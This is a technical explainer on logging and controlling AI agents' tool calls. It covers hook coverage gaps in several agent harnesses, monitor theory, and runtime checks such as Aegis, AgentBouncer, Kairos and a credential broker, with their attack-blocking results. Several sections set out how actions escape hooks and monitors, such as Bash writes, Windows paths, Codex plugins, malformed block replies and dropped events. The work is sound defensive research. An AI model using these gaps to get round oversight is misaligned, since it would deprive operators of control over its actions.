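According to OpenClaw's *Codex hook boundaries*, `llm_input` and `llm_output` on Codex turns are observations from OpenClaw's adapter, not exact copies of what Codex sent to the model. Codex keeps the authoritative record of the tools it runs itself. OpenClaw relays some of these calls to plugins before they run, but receives only a completion notice for others. For those, `after_tool_call` still produces a log entry, but OpenClaw could not have stopped the tool.

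Hermes can use Codex too. Nous Research's *codex app server runtime* (May 2026) says that Codex then reads and writes files and runs commands natively, and brings its own plugins, including one that can send Gmail messages. Hermes calls the `pre_tool_call` hook from its own tool-running code. Unless Hermes relays Codex's calls to that hook, Codex could presumably send the quarterly report through the Gmail plugin without triggering the hook.

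OpenClaw's events also differ depending on what started the turn. According to OpenClaw's *Hook reference*, a plugin can restrict `before_agent_reply` to scheduled jobs, so that it never runs for a person's message. Scheduled jobs are also harder to attribute because they have no sender, which leaves the sender fields absent. Some events carry a job identifier, but `before_tool_call` does not. A May 2026 edition of the guide still listed that identifier for `before_tool_call`, so an audit script written that spring may rely on a field that has since been removed.

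### Same events, different settings

Claude Code seems more uniform. According to Anthropic's reference, it fires the same hook events in the terminal, code editors, the desktop app and cloud sessions. But an event does nothing unless a hook is registered for it, and cloud sessions don't read the settings file in the user's home directory. An audit hook placed there would record sessions on the laptop but not in the cloud. Hooks in the project's settings file are copied with the repository, and an administrator can set hooks for the whole organisation.

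Calls to the `EndConversation` tool skip both `PreToolUse` and `PostToolUse`, so a log built from those two events won't include these calls.

The Agent SDK differs again because a program drives the agent and there is no interactive screen. Anthropic notes that several notification types, such as the one for an idle prompt, come from interface code that SDK sessions don't run. A Python program, unlike a TypeScript one, can't register a callback for the start or end of a session, but its developer can use a shell hook in a settings file if the program loads that file. Hooks may also not fire when the agent reaches its turn limit, because the session ends first. Runaway tasks are the most likely to reach that limit, and an auditor would probably want a record of how they ended.

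### The declared call and what the program does

A hook on one tool misses the same action done with another, such as an email sent from a terminal instead of the email tool. It can also miss part of what its own tool does, because the arguments may not describe everything.

One of Anthropic's SDK examples is a hook meant to block changes to `.env` files, which often hold passwords. It runs for the `Write` and `Edit` tools and denies any path that ends in `/.env`. The hook can miss changes even within the same client on the same machine. If Claude writes the file with a Bash command, the hook doesn't run. On Windows, the hook runs, but the path has backslashes, so the comparison fails and the write goes ahead.

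Extending the filter to Bash only partly helps. Since release 2.1.314 of Claude Code, a hook that filters for `Bash` also runs for commands from a tool called `Monitor`, but only at `PreToolUse` and `PermissionRequest`. A logger that filters for `Bash` at `PostToolUse` would apparently still miss `Monitor` commands. A logger without a filter avoids this problem but records more entries.

Even a hook that runs for every command receives only the command's text. If the agent runs `python send_report.py`, that text doesn't show how many emails the script might send, or whether it might start another program that keeps running after the script exits. Hermes passes terminal output to a hook called `transform_terminal_output`, including output from background processes when it is on its way to the model or the chat. But if a process prints nothing, the hook has no output to record. The full list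 of files opened and servers contacted is available only at the level of the operating system or the network, where a sandbox could also enforce limits.

### Text that acts when a client displays it

A reply can cause an action after it leaves the harness. Many clients display formatted text and may fetch an image as soon as they show a message that contains its address. Some chat services also fetch linked pages to build previews. These requests go to outside servers without a tool call and often without a click. Since an address can contain data, a request may also send part of the conversation to the server.

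No tool hook runs when a client loads an image from an address in the agent's reply. A log of the reply includes the address, but it can't show whether anything fetched it, because that depends on the client. A plain terminal prints the address as text and makes no request, while a desktop app might load the image. Any record of the request would be in the client, the chat service or the network.

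### How to state coverage

A coverage claim should specify which paths and events are logged, not just which product. "We log our Hermes agent" could describe the tutorial's sample hook, which records nothing from the terminal. A claim that someone could check would be more like "On Hermes v0.23.4, our plugin at `post_tool_call` records the arguments and results of every tool that Hermes itself runs, for requests from Telegram, the terminal and scheduled jobs." This names the version and the runtime, and a reader can tell that it doesn't cover slash commands, auxiliary calls or tools that Codex runs.

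For the quarterly report, that claim would cover the email tool on all three paths. If a shell script sends the email, the claim would cover only the command and its output. The operator can write a first draft of such a claim from documentation, but seven cells in the Hermes table are listed as "not stated". For those paths, the operator has to send a marked, harmless request and look for it in the log.

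## Can observation alone mediate an agent's actions?

Observation alone cannot mediate an agent's actions, because an observer by definition has no power to stop them. Even if a plugin received a copy of every tool call on every interface path, the agent could still email the draft accounts, and the plugin would accurately record the email without preventing it. Observation still supplies the information that a check needs, and in some deployments it is all an operator needs.

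### Four conditions

A check mediates an action only if four things are true:

1. The action reaches the check, in enough detail for the check to judge it.
2. It arrives before the effect occurs.
3. The check's answer can change what happens.
4. The agent has no other route to the same effect.

A passive observer can receive every action in full, and can receive it before it runs, as code at Hermes's `pre_command` hook often does. But it can't change the outcome. According to Nous Research, if a plugin at `pre_command` returns an instruction to block, Hermes notes it in the debug log and runs the command. Routing every action through the observer makes the log complete, which is valuable, but still doesn't allow the observer to stop an action, such as sending an email.

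Code can also merely observe at a point where the harness would let it intervene. Nous Research gives two short samples for `pre_tool_call`, a hook that lets a plugin block a tool. One logs each call, with the arguments cut to 200 characters. The other prints a warning when the agent is about to run a terminal command or change a file. Neither returns a decision, so the tool runs even when the user has been warned that it is potentially dangerous. An auditor therefore has to read the plugin's code as well as the hook's description.

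### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked what a monitor can enforce if it follows a program's steps and terminates the program when the next step would break the policy. His answer is that it can enforce only *safety properties*, which are policies that some bad thing never happens. The argument has three parts:

- The monitor has one run in front of it, so the policy must judge each run by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs.
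- The monitor has no information about the future. If a run is in violation now, it must stop the run, even if later steps would have put things right.
- The monitor must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

Formally, if a run σ violates a policy *P*, then there is some step *i* such that the first *i* steps of σ, followed by any continuation τ, still violate *P*.

Schneider's example is a policy of "no Send after FileRead". The monitor has two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows every step. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to "file read", where it still allows everything except sending a message. If the program tries to send one, the monitor ends the run. In the quarterly report example, this monitor would stop the agent from sending the email if it had opened either version of the report.

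That policy is much stricter than anyone would want for this job, as such policies tend to be. The operator probably wants to stop emails from revealing unpublished figures. Whether an email reveals something depends partly on what the agent would have written if the figures had been different, so a single run isn't enough to determine it. Schneider points out that monitors said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule, one that guarantees there are no leaks but may also block harmless messages.

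A halting monitor can't make an agent take a required action either. In another of Schneider's examples, it can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but the seller may stop instead. Likewise, it could prevent an agent from reporting success before the email tool has run, but it couldn't ensure that the email was sent.

Some safety properties can't be enforced because the monitor can't prevent the step that would violate them. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can detect when the limit passes, but it can't stop time from passing.

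*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides actions into *controllable* ones, which a monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it can't. A ban on logins for three time units after a failure is enforceable even though the failure and the passage of time are only observable, because the monitor can refuse the login. A requirement to deliver within three time units of a request is not enforceable, because the violation happens when time runs out, and the monitor can't stop the clock.

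Their definition also determines what a pure observer, a monitor that can only observe actions, can enforce. Such a monitor can't refuse an action, so the definition requires it to accept any action that follows a compliant run. A run that hasn't started is compliant, so the monitor must accept the first action, whatever it is, then the second, and so on through every possible run. But the definition also requires the accepted runs to be exactly the compliant ones. A pure observer can therefore enforce only a policy that no possible run would break, and such a policy doesn't need a monitor.

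### Monitors that suppress and insert actions

Ending the whole run because of one bad email is drastic. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treat a monitor as an editor that takes in the actions a program attempts and puts out the actions that really happen. They compare four kinds:

| Monitor | What it can do | With the quarterly report |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Halt the run | End the turn when the agent tries to email the draft |
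| Suppression automaton | Halt the run or drop single actions | Drop the email and let the agent continue |
| Insertion automaton | Halt the run or add actions | Add a request for approval before the email |
| Edit automaton | All of these | Replace the email with one that has the final version attached |

Ligatti and colleagues require any such monitor to be sound and transparent. *Soundness* means that the actions it outputs always obey the policy. *Transparency* means that it leaves the meaning of compliant runs unchanged. An observer outputs exactly what it receives, so it is transparent, but it is sound only if the agent never attempts a violation.

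How much the extra powers add depends on the definition of enforcement. Under the strict definition, the monitor must pass on each action of a compliant run before it considers the next. If the program can attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds of monitor enforce exactly the safety properties and differ only in how they treat a run that breaks the policy. Under a looser definition, when a run complies, the output only has to be equivalent to it in meaning, which lets some monitors do more. For example, a suppression automaton can drop an unauthenticated login and wait for an authenticated one to follow. A truncation automaton would have to decide immediately whether to permit a login that might never be authenticated or end a run that might have complied.

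Agents probably benefit less than ordinary programs from a monitor that can delay actions until it has more information. The model usually needs each tool's result before it can generate the next call, and Ligatti and colleagues note that the strict definition often suits programs that work this way. A monitor that held back an email would still have to give the model some result in the meantime. In practice, harnesses use simpler powers such as suppression. When Hermes blocks a tool call, for example, it suppresses the call and returns an error message.

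### Hooks that accept a decision and hooks that don't

The May 2026 edition of OpenClaw's hook guide uses bold for the eleven hooks that accept a decision, such as to block, cancel or require approval, and describes all the others as observation-only. This distinction is useful, but it isn't quite the one between mediation and observation, because a harness can accept a decision after the action has happened.

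| Hook | Runs before the effect | Harness acts on the answer | What the answer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw `before_tool_call` | Yes | Yes | Whether and how the tool runs |
| OpenClaw `tool_result_persist` | No | Yes | The message made from the tool's result |
| OpenClaw `after_tool_call` | No | No | Nothing |
| Hermes `pre_api_request` | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Azure SRE Agent `PostToolUse` | No | Yes | What the agent learns about the result |

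Only `before_tool_call` can mediate the tool call. The labels can also make a hook seem less powerful than it is. OpenClaw's `before_model_resolve` isn't in bold, but a plugin can use it to replace the model that will run the turn.

Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* is the guide for Azure SRE Agent, which investigates incidents and runs tools in cloud systems. It warns that a `PostToolUse` hook, which runs after the tool, can't stop `rm -rf` from deleting a folder and its contents, and recommends the hook for auditing, not prevention. The hook can still return a "block", but this only withholds the tool's output and gives the agent the hook's reason instead. If the tool has already sent an email, the agent may assume the email failed and send another. Microsoft's harness comes close to encouraging such repeats by sub-agents, because when a `PostToolUse` hook asks for human approval, the harness withholds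 the output and tells the sub-agent to try another approach.

Microsoft's web portal currently offers `PostToolUse` hooks but not `PreToolUse` hooks, which operators have to configure through an API or a YAML file. Someone who adds hooks only through the portal can therefore audit tool calls but can't block them.

Even a hook that runs in time may fail to block an action. On Azure SRE Agent, a hook can be a prompt that a second model answers. If that model returns `{"decision": "block"}` instead of the required `{"ok": false}` with a reason, Microsoft's harness treats the answer as malformed and lets the action proceed.

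### Why an observer may miss events

A harness waits for a check to finish but often doesn't wait for an observer, so it must store events until the observer's code can process them. For example, Hermes puts streamed text in a queue of limited size and drops the oldest events when the queue is full.

The number of events lost depends on how fast they arrive and how fast the observer handles them. Suppose *a* events arrive per second and the observer handles *b* per second, with *b* smaller than *a*. A queue with room for *K* events fills after *K*/(*a* − *b*) seconds, and from then on a fraction 1 − *b*/*a* of events is lost. In a hypothetical case where 50 events arrive per second, the observer handles 40 and the queue holds 1,000, the queue fills after 100 seconds and the log then misses one event in five. If the observer stalls for 30 seconds, 1,500 events arrive and the first 500 are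 lost.

A larger queue only postpones the loss. The harness could prevent it by making the agent wait until the queue has room, but that would give the observer the power to delay the agent. Guaranteeing a complete log therefore requires either some control over the agent or unlimited storage.

Hermes's tool hooks illustrate the trade-off. By default, the harness waits up to 30 seconds for a Python callback at `post_tool_call`, then continues without it. Nous Research's documentation suggests that the harness also skips later calls to that callback while the old one is still running. An audit plugin stuck on a slow disk could therefore miss several tool calls. At `pre_tool_call`, the same delay blocks the tool, so a plain logger can halt the agent when its disk fills up, although nobody wrote it as a check. Some operators may want this, since no tool then runs without a log entry for the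 attempt, but the entry can't include the result because the tool hasn't run yet.

### How much happens before an alert reaches someone

Suppose an action takes 0.2 seconds and an alert about it reaches a person after 30 seconds. The agent can complete 30 / 0.2 = 150 further actions in that time. If the person then needs a minute to read the alert and press stop, the total is 450.

These figures are sensitive to the time per action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) puts this time at roughly 100 milliseconds to several seconds.

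| Time per action | Further actions in 30 seconds | Further actions in 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 300 | 900 |
| 0.2 seconds | 150 | 450 |
| 1.2 seconds | 25 | 75 |
| 5 seconds | 6 | 18 |

The 1.2-second row is for an agent that waits one second for the model before each 0.2-second action. Nian and colleagues say a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so 150 is too high for an agent that consults the model before every action. It is realistic if the model requests many calls at once or writes a script that loops. Ten sub-agents working in parallel would multiply any of these numbers by ten.

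Whether the delay matters depends on how the harm accumulates. Suppose an agent is wrongly deleting 10,000 customer records, one every 0.2 seconds, and someone stops it as soon as an alert arrives about 30 seconds later. About 150 records are lost, but monitoring has saved more than 9,800. If the agent instead emails the draft accounts to the wrong person, that single action does all the harm, so even an alert within a millisecond would be too late.

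In the case of the deletions, the alert saves records only if a person responds by pressing stop. This makes the stop button an enforcement point for every deletion after the alert. It enforces a weaker policy than "no wrongful deletions", and it works only if the alert arrives and the person is awake.

Checking each action automatically before it runs adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a firewall that checks tool calls before they run. This adds about 4% to an action that takes 0.2 seconds. Speed is therefore a poor reason to prefer alerts to automatic checks, though a check that requires human approval is delayed until the person responds.

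### When "mediation" means presence

Tallam uses "mediation" differently. In the Five-Plane architecture, mediation means that the governance system is present at a given point, where it observes what is happening, evaluates the relevant policies and produces a decision, usually to let the agent continue. *Enforcement* is the subset of cases in which the system blocks, modifies, deflects or rolls back. The architecture has seven such points, from the formation of a plan, through the tool call, to the sealing of the audit record.

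Tallam's full requirement, "stop-anywhere mediation", excludes a passive logger, even though one may seem to fit this definition. The system must be able to intervene at all seven points in any of six ways: pause, escalate, narrow the agent's permissions, modify, defer or roll back. A logger can do none of these. The disagreement with the older usage is mostly about words, since a check that could have stopped an email but let it through has mediated it in both senses. The broad definition is still easy to misuse, so if a vendor claims to "mediate every action", the buyer should ask what happens to an action that the policy forbids.

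Tallam's choice of word implies that a system should be present even where it isn't meant to stop anything. Later decisions depend on what happened earlier. Schneider's monitor can refuse the Send only because it received the FileRead, which it allowed. A check that receives only the email call may be unable to detect that the agent has just read an unpublished file. This is a good argument for observing widely, though it doesn't establish that every deployment needs all seven points. Tallam concedes that plan formation, in theory the most powerful point, is where most current agent software offers the least explicit hook.

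Whether a correction after the event counts as enforcement depends on whether the action can be reversed. Tallam counts rollback as enforcement, where the system runs a compensating action for each effect to be reversed. Ligatti and colleagues treat a forbidden access as final because a program can't "un-access" a file. Both are right about their own examples. An agent can delete a calendar entry that it created by mistake, but it can't make the finance chief forget a figure. Tallam accepts that nobody can unsend an email, and would require explicit authorization for irreversible actions.

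### When observation is enough

Observation can be enough when the harm that builds up before someone responds, less whatever they can undo, is small enough to accept. Three kinds of action often pass this test:

- Reversible actions, such as edits to a document with a full version history.
- Slow actions, such as a batch of letters that the agent prepares in the evening and a printer produces the next morning.
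- Low-stakes actions, such as renaming files in a test folder.

A tool's name doesn't determine whether an action is reversible. Writing a file is reversible in a folder with version history, but not if another program reads the file a second later and pays the invoices in it.

Checks can also interrupt harmless actions, which observers don't do. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set but also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). For an agent that only tidies a test folder, those interruptions may cause more trouble than the check prevents.

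Some evidence is available only to an observer. A check that runs before the email tool receives the address and the attachment, but it can't record whether the mail server accepted the message. Code at Hermes's `post_tool_call` receives the result and also runs for blocked calls. If nobody records these facts at the time, a later investigation may not be able to recover them, so even an operator who runs a strict check before every tool call needs an observer after it.

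Deterrence is harder to assess. People who know that a log names them may be more careful about what they ask an agent to do, but it is less clear that logging deters a model. In Microsoft's sample audit hook, the harness adds a message to the conversation after each tool call, telling the agent that the call "was recorded". This message might influence what the model does next, but operators shouldn't rely on it, especially when the agent has picked up malicious instructions from a web page.

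Operators can also delay an action so that there is time to respond to an alert. An observer can't stop an email itself, but if an outbox holds outgoing email for two minutes, an alert that arrives after 30 seconds leaves 90 seconds to read the message and cancel it there.

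## Where can a check stop an action before it takes effect?

A check can stop an action at any point between the model's request and the final, irreversible step. The outbox that holds email for two minutes is one such point, near the end, and an email passes several others on the way. The harness reads the model's request for the email tool. The tool is a program that goes through the operating system to open the report file and connect to the mail server. The message then leaves the machine, and the mail server accepts it because it comes with a valid password or token.

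Researchers have built checks at each of these places: Aegis at the tool call, AgentBouncer at the operating system, Kairos at the edge of the machine, and the Sovereign Execution Broker at the credential. An early check gets a clear description of what the agent is trying to do, but the agent may have other ways to do it that avoid the check. A later check leaves fewer ways around it, but has less information for deciding whether a particular email should be sent.

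### At the tool call: Aegis

A developer installs Aegis by adding two lines to the agent's program, as Yuan, Su and Zhao explain in *AEGIS* (2026). These load a library that intercepts the model provider's responses. Suppose a response asks for the email tool, with the finance chief's address, a subject and the path of the draft report:

1. The library sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server and suspends the call.
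2. The server collects every piece of text in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting. If there is too much to collect, it treats the call as suspicious.
3. It compares the text with 22 patterns, for example for database attacks, paths to password files and personal data.
4. It checks the call against the operator's policies. One of these could reject any attachment with "draft" in its file name.
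5. It answers "allow", "block" or "pending". A pending call goes to a human reviewer.

That policy keeps the draft inside the company. Without it, the outcome depends on how the server rates an email address, which it lists as personal data.

The server receives the attachment's path but not the figures in the file, so a draft saved as `report.pdf` would satisfy the policy. It also receives no information about what the email tool does once it runs. Yuan and colleagues assume that the library and the server can be trusted, and they say Aegis doesn't cover tool or API calls made outside the program that loads the library.

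Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that the tool call is the natural place to decide whether to allow an action. A check there can consider together the user who asked, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the password and the service that receives the request, which may all be different parties. The main objection is that scripts can do things that don't appear in any tool call.

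### The Aegis results

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks, but Yuan and colleagues both chose the attacks and wrote the detection rules. They took the attacks from techniques documented by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities, and from earlier benchmarks for agent security. The result is therefore good evidence that the rules work on known kinds of attack but weak evidence about new ones, which Yuan and colleagues accept Aegis may miss. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, a firewall that misses 6% of attacks would block all 48 about one time in twenty.

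Nian and colleagues' figures for Aegis come from this same experiment, not from a replication, and the two papers share two authors. Nian and colleagues say the results don't show that one runtime layer solves agent safety.

Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Yuan and colleagues ran everything locally, so a remote server would add network time.

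A false-alarm rate of 1.2% (six of 500 benign calls) can interrupt an agent often if it makes many calls. If each benign call has an independent 1.2% chance of a false stop, an agent that makes 200 of them can expect 2.4 false stops. The chance of at least one false stop passes 50% at 58 calls and reaches about 91% at 200 (1 − 0.988²⁰⁰).

The calls are probably not independent, though. All six false alarms came from database queries with an "or" in their conditions, which resemble a common database attack. An agent that only sends email may never trigger this rule, while one that looks up customers "in Leeds or York" all day could trigger it constantly until the operator makes an exception for that tool.

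*Parallax* (2026) shows that a stricter setting can block many more legitimate actions while stopping few additional attacks. Its default configuration blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest one blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the legitimate actions. The default's lack of false stops is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because a check with Aegis's 1.2% false-stop rate would get through 50 independent legitimate actions without an error about 55% of the time.

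### At the system call: AgentBouncer

A script like `send_report.py` still has to ask the operating system for every file it opens and every connection it makes. Such a request is a *system call*, and Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, put their check there. They built it for agents that write software, but the steps for an email would be much the same:

1. Before the email tool runs, the harness gives AgentBouncer the tool's description and the model output that led to the call. AgentBouncer already has the user's request.
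2. The tool tries to open the draft. AgentBouncer intercepts the system call before the operating system executes it.
3. AgentBouncer looks for a decision it has already made on the same access, then for a preset rule, then for an earlier approval that covers the whole folder.
4. If it finds none of these, it asks a language model, the *arbiter*, how necessary the access is for the task and how safe it is. The less necessary the access seems, the surer the arbiter has to be that it is safe.
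5. The tool tries to contact the mail server, and a network proxy submits that request for a decision in the same way.

AgentBouncer would probably let this email go. The user's request requires opening a quarterly report and contacting the company's mail server, and these two accesses don't show that the agent picked the wrong version. Joos and Pradel designed the system to prevent harm from attacks, not from poor choices among legitimate files.

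A check at this level can identify which file a program opens and which server it contacts, but not necessarily what the email says. If the email tool is a hosted service, AgentBouncer can stop the request to that service, but it can't check the service's own system calls, which happen on another machine. The operator has to trust the operating system, its installed tools, the harness and the model provider. The tools run in a container separate from AgentBouncer so that they can't switch it off.

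One of Joos and Pradel's tests shows why the check has to come before the system call. A malicious tool validates code, as advertised, but also deletes a system file. An earlier defence, AgentSentinel, identified the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent finished its task.

The full evaluation of AgentBouncer combined 85 attack goals, based on an existing benchmark, with real bug-fixing tasks. Each goal reached the agent in four ways: injected instructions, a malicious tool, a malicious script on the machine, and tests in the code repository. Of the resulting 340 attacks, 338 (99.41%) succeeded against an unprotected agent and 36 (10.59%) against an agent with AgentBouncer. Without an attack, the protected agent solved 72.94% of its tasks and the unprotected one 71.47%, a difference probably due to chance. One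 of the six defences in the comparison stopped about as many attacks, but the agent using it solved only about 1% of the tasks.

AgentBouncer caused only 0.25% of benign tool calls to fail. If we again assume that failures are independent, 200 calls would produce an average of 0.5 false stops and a 39% chance of at least one. AgentBouncer also adds 47 seconds per task. That delay is tolerable for an agent that fixes bugs unattended, but a user waiting in a chat for a one-line confirmation would notice it.

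### At the edge of an isolated machine: Kairos

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, run the whole agent inside a small virtual machine and check whatever leaves it. The agent needs no changes. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all reach the check as file operations or network requests.

Kairos can also postpone its decision. It releases an effect, refuses it, or *defers* it, which means that it holds the effect back while the agent keeps working. With the quarterly report, this could go as follows:

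1. The agent opens both versions of the report in a shared folder. Kairos notes where the data came from.
2. The email tool sends the message, with the draft attached, to a mail service on the web. A proxy at the edge of the machine decrypts the request.
3. Kairos applies the operator's policy, which lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. If the policy clears the draft for this address, Kairos releases the email. If the policy forbids it, Kairos refuses.
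4. If the policy doesn't settle the matter, Kairos holds the email and gives the agent a stand-in response that reports success.
5. A *decision oracle*, by default a language model but possibly a human, considers the user's task and everything the agent has done so far, then releases or refuses the email.

Kairos puts a held file change in a copy that only the agent can use, and later applies or discards that copy. If the agent needs a real answer to continue, such as the contents of a web page, Kairos has no substitute to give it and has to complete the check before sending the request.

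Waiting helps because harmless work and the start of an attack can look identical. In Hempel and colleagues' example, an online guide tells the agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many projects have such scripts. Kairos holds the new file while the agent continues and saves a version. The script then tries to send a private key to an outside server. The policy blocks that request, which is also good grounds for the oracle to discard the script. In terms of the theory of enforceable policies, Kairos can suppress an action and insert it later.

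The stand-in response has an awkward consequence for the user. Kairos doesn't hold the agent's replies, so the agent could report "I've sent the quarterly report" while the email is still waiting. If the oracle then refuses, the confirmation is false. (Checking reply text before the user reads it is a separate problem.)

Kairos guarantees that every outside effect passes the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent, but they require that the machine has no other channels out, that the host and the monitor work correctly, and that the model provider doesn't cooperate with the attacker. They don't ensure that Kairos releases the right effects. That depends on the policy, the oracle and the tracking of where data came from, and the tracking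 works only if the agent doesn't deliberately disguise the data.

On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of injected instructions, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of its benign tasks, compared with 82.7% without protection. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse everything the policy couldn't settle instead of deferring it, attack success stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of benign tasks. This comparison is the best evidence for deferral, which roughly doubled the number of benign tasks completed. Kairos adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request, but a deferred effect also has to wait for the oracle.

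### At the credential: the Sovereign Execution Broker

An agent without the password to the mail server can't send email by any route. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, build on this idea for agents that manage cloud systems. The agent holds no credentials that could change anything, and a separate service, the *broker*, holds them all. For email, the company would have to set up its mail server to accept the agent's messages only from the broker:

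1. The agent proposes a contract that names the operation (send an email), the target (the finance chief's mailbox) and the details, such as a digital fingerprint of the attachment.
2. An admission service checks the proposal against company rules and issues a signed certificate with an expiry time and a single-use number.
3. The agent submits the certificate together with the actual request. The broker checks that the signature is valid, that the request matches the contract, that nobody has revoked the certificate or used its number, and that neither the policy nor the state of the target has changed in the meantime.
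4. The broker marks the number as used, creates a short-lived credential for this one action and sends the email.
5. It signs a record of the result.

If the certificate covers the final version and the agent submits the draft, the fingerprints differ and the broker refuses to send it. But the broker enforces the admission service's decision, so it will send the draft if that service has certified it.

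The check for changes matters when time passes between approval and action. In He and Yu's example, an agent gets permission to open a firewall port for part of a network, and someone decommissions that part before the agent acts. The broker rejects the request even though the certificate was valid when issued. A finance chief who changes jobs between Friday's approval and Monday's scheduled email would be a similar case.

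The broker receives the exact request and the current state of its target, but only for actions that need a credential, which excludes actions such as reading a local file. The operator must trust the signing keys, the service that announces revocations and, above all, the target system's access rules. The broker refuses any request whose limits nobody can enforce. If the mail server can't restrict a credential to one recipient, a proxy under the broker's control has to do it.

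He and Yu tested a prototype on Amazon's cloud and on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. They measured its delay, how quickly revocations took effect, whether it detected changes in the target, and how it behaved when they caused faults. Their security claim holds only if the target rejects every identity except the broker's. An old mail password in a configuration file would break that condition, so an operator has to look for leftover credentials before relying on the broker.

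### When the check itself breaks

When a `pre_tool_call` check times out, Hermes blocks the tool call, but it skips most other hooks that time out. According to Nous Research, an operator can raise the 30-second limit to ten minutes or switch it off. After a check hangs, Hermes waits 60 seconds before running it again and apparently keeps blocking tools in the meantime. One stuck plugin can therefore stop an agent's work for over a minute, though Hermes gives a warning that names the plugin.

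An invalid answer has the opposite effect. Hermes requires a "block" decision to include a reason and ignores answers that don't fit the required format, so if a plugin returned "block" with an empty reason, the tool would run. A test that only crashes the check wouldn't reveal this, so an operator should also test a malformed refusal.

When a policy server is down, an agent's tool calls can either be blocked (failing closed) or run unchecked (failing open), and both can do damage. A server that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and an agent that makes five tool calls a minute would make roughly 216 calls in that time. Blocking is clearly better for emails with unpublished accounts, but most operators would rather let a search in a test folder run unchecked.

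He and Yu's broker rejects a request that doesn't match its certificate. If the target has changed slightly, the broker can ask the agent to apply for a new certificate. If it can't reach the revocation service, it fails closed. After a crash that may have interrupted an action, it treats the certificate as used unless it can prove that nothing happened. An email could therefore go unsent, but the broker won't send it twice. Under Kairos, an email that nobody has decided on stays where it is.

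### Human approval

Some actions need a person's judgement, and all four positions can allow for it. According to *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), existing harnesses range from requiring no approval, through one-off confirmations, to policies that determine which actions need approval. In Hermes, a plugin at `pre_tool_call` can ask for approval, and the tool stays blocked if the person declines, doesn't answer in time or can't be reached because of an error. If one plugin asks for approval and another blocks the call, the call is blocked, whichever plugin ran first.

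With Aegis, the reviewer gets the tool's name, its full arguments and the reasons for the alert. The agent waits while the library checks for a decision every two seconds, for up to five minutes. This is reasonable in office hours, but usually nobody will be available to review a scheduled job that runs at six in the morning. A human oracle in Kairos would have more time, because the agent can continue while the email is held.

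Under complete mediation, an approval doesn't carry over to a changed retry. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a task in which an agent may send the public part of a private report to one colleague, once. The approval applies only to that exact call, and the system uses it up before the email tool runs. It no longer applies if the agent edits the text or generates it again with identical wording, because the system treats regenerated text as a new value. A failed attempt also uses up the permission to send, for much the same reason that the broker doesn't reuse a certificate.

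The reviewer can still be wrong, especially when there are many requests. Shivakumar and colleagues say their system checks whether an approval exists, not whether it was wise. If one call in 10,000 is an attack and a firewall with Aegis's error rate sends every flagged call to a reviewer, the reviewer gets about 120 false alarms for each real attack. After a hundred false alarms, the reviewer is probably not reading each call's arguments very carefully.

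### What to tell the agent after a refusal

When a check refuses an action, the model generates its next step from the message it gets back. A bare "permission denied" looks like a technical fault, so the model may retry or look for another tool. A better message would be: "No email was sent. The attachment is a draft, and policy allows only final reports. Attach the final version or ask the user." This message includes the outcome, the reason for the refusal, and the agent's permitted next steps.

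Hermes passes the reason for a block to the model as the tool's error message. When AgentBouncer refuses a system call from a running program, the call fails with a permission error. The program may report that error badly or not at all, so AgentBouncer adds a list of what it refused to the tool's output. The program may also have already done part of its work. If a script sends five emails and the check refuses the fourth, the agent has to learn that three have already gone out, or it may send all five again. Kairos has to correct a success message that the agent has already received and perhaps passed on to the user.

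### The four positions compared

The designs can't be ranked from the published results because each was tested differently. Aegis was tested on 48 hand-picked attacks, AgentBouncer on attacks on coding agents at work, and Kairos on a public benchmark with a different definition of success. The designs can also be combined. A company could check file names at the tool call, run the agent in an isolated machine to limit what its scripts can do, and keep the mail password with a broker.

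None of the four would reliably catch the draft on its own. Someone has to write a rule that drafts may not leave the finance folder, or at least give a reviewer enough information to notice when one does. The tool call is the easiest place to apply that rule if the file name identifies the draft, and the edge of the machine is better if only the contents do.

| Position | Visibility | Bypass risk | Delay | Quality of evidence |
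|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call (Aegis) | The tool's name and arguments, but not what the tool then does | High if the agent can run scripts or make calls outside the covered program | 8.3 ms median per call; up to five minutes for a reviewer | A signed record of the request and the decision; weak on actual effects |
| System call (AgentBouncer) | Files, processes and connections on the machine, with the task as context; not work done on other machines | Lower, because scripts need system calls too | 47 seconds per task on average | Precise about which resources a tool tried to use; less so about the content of messages |
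| Edge of an isolated machine (Kairos) | Every file change and network request that leaves; not the agent's internal steps | Low if the machine has no other channel out | About 1.9 ms per file operation and 1.2 ms per request, plus the oracle's time | A complete trace of outside effects, but without the tool call behind each one |
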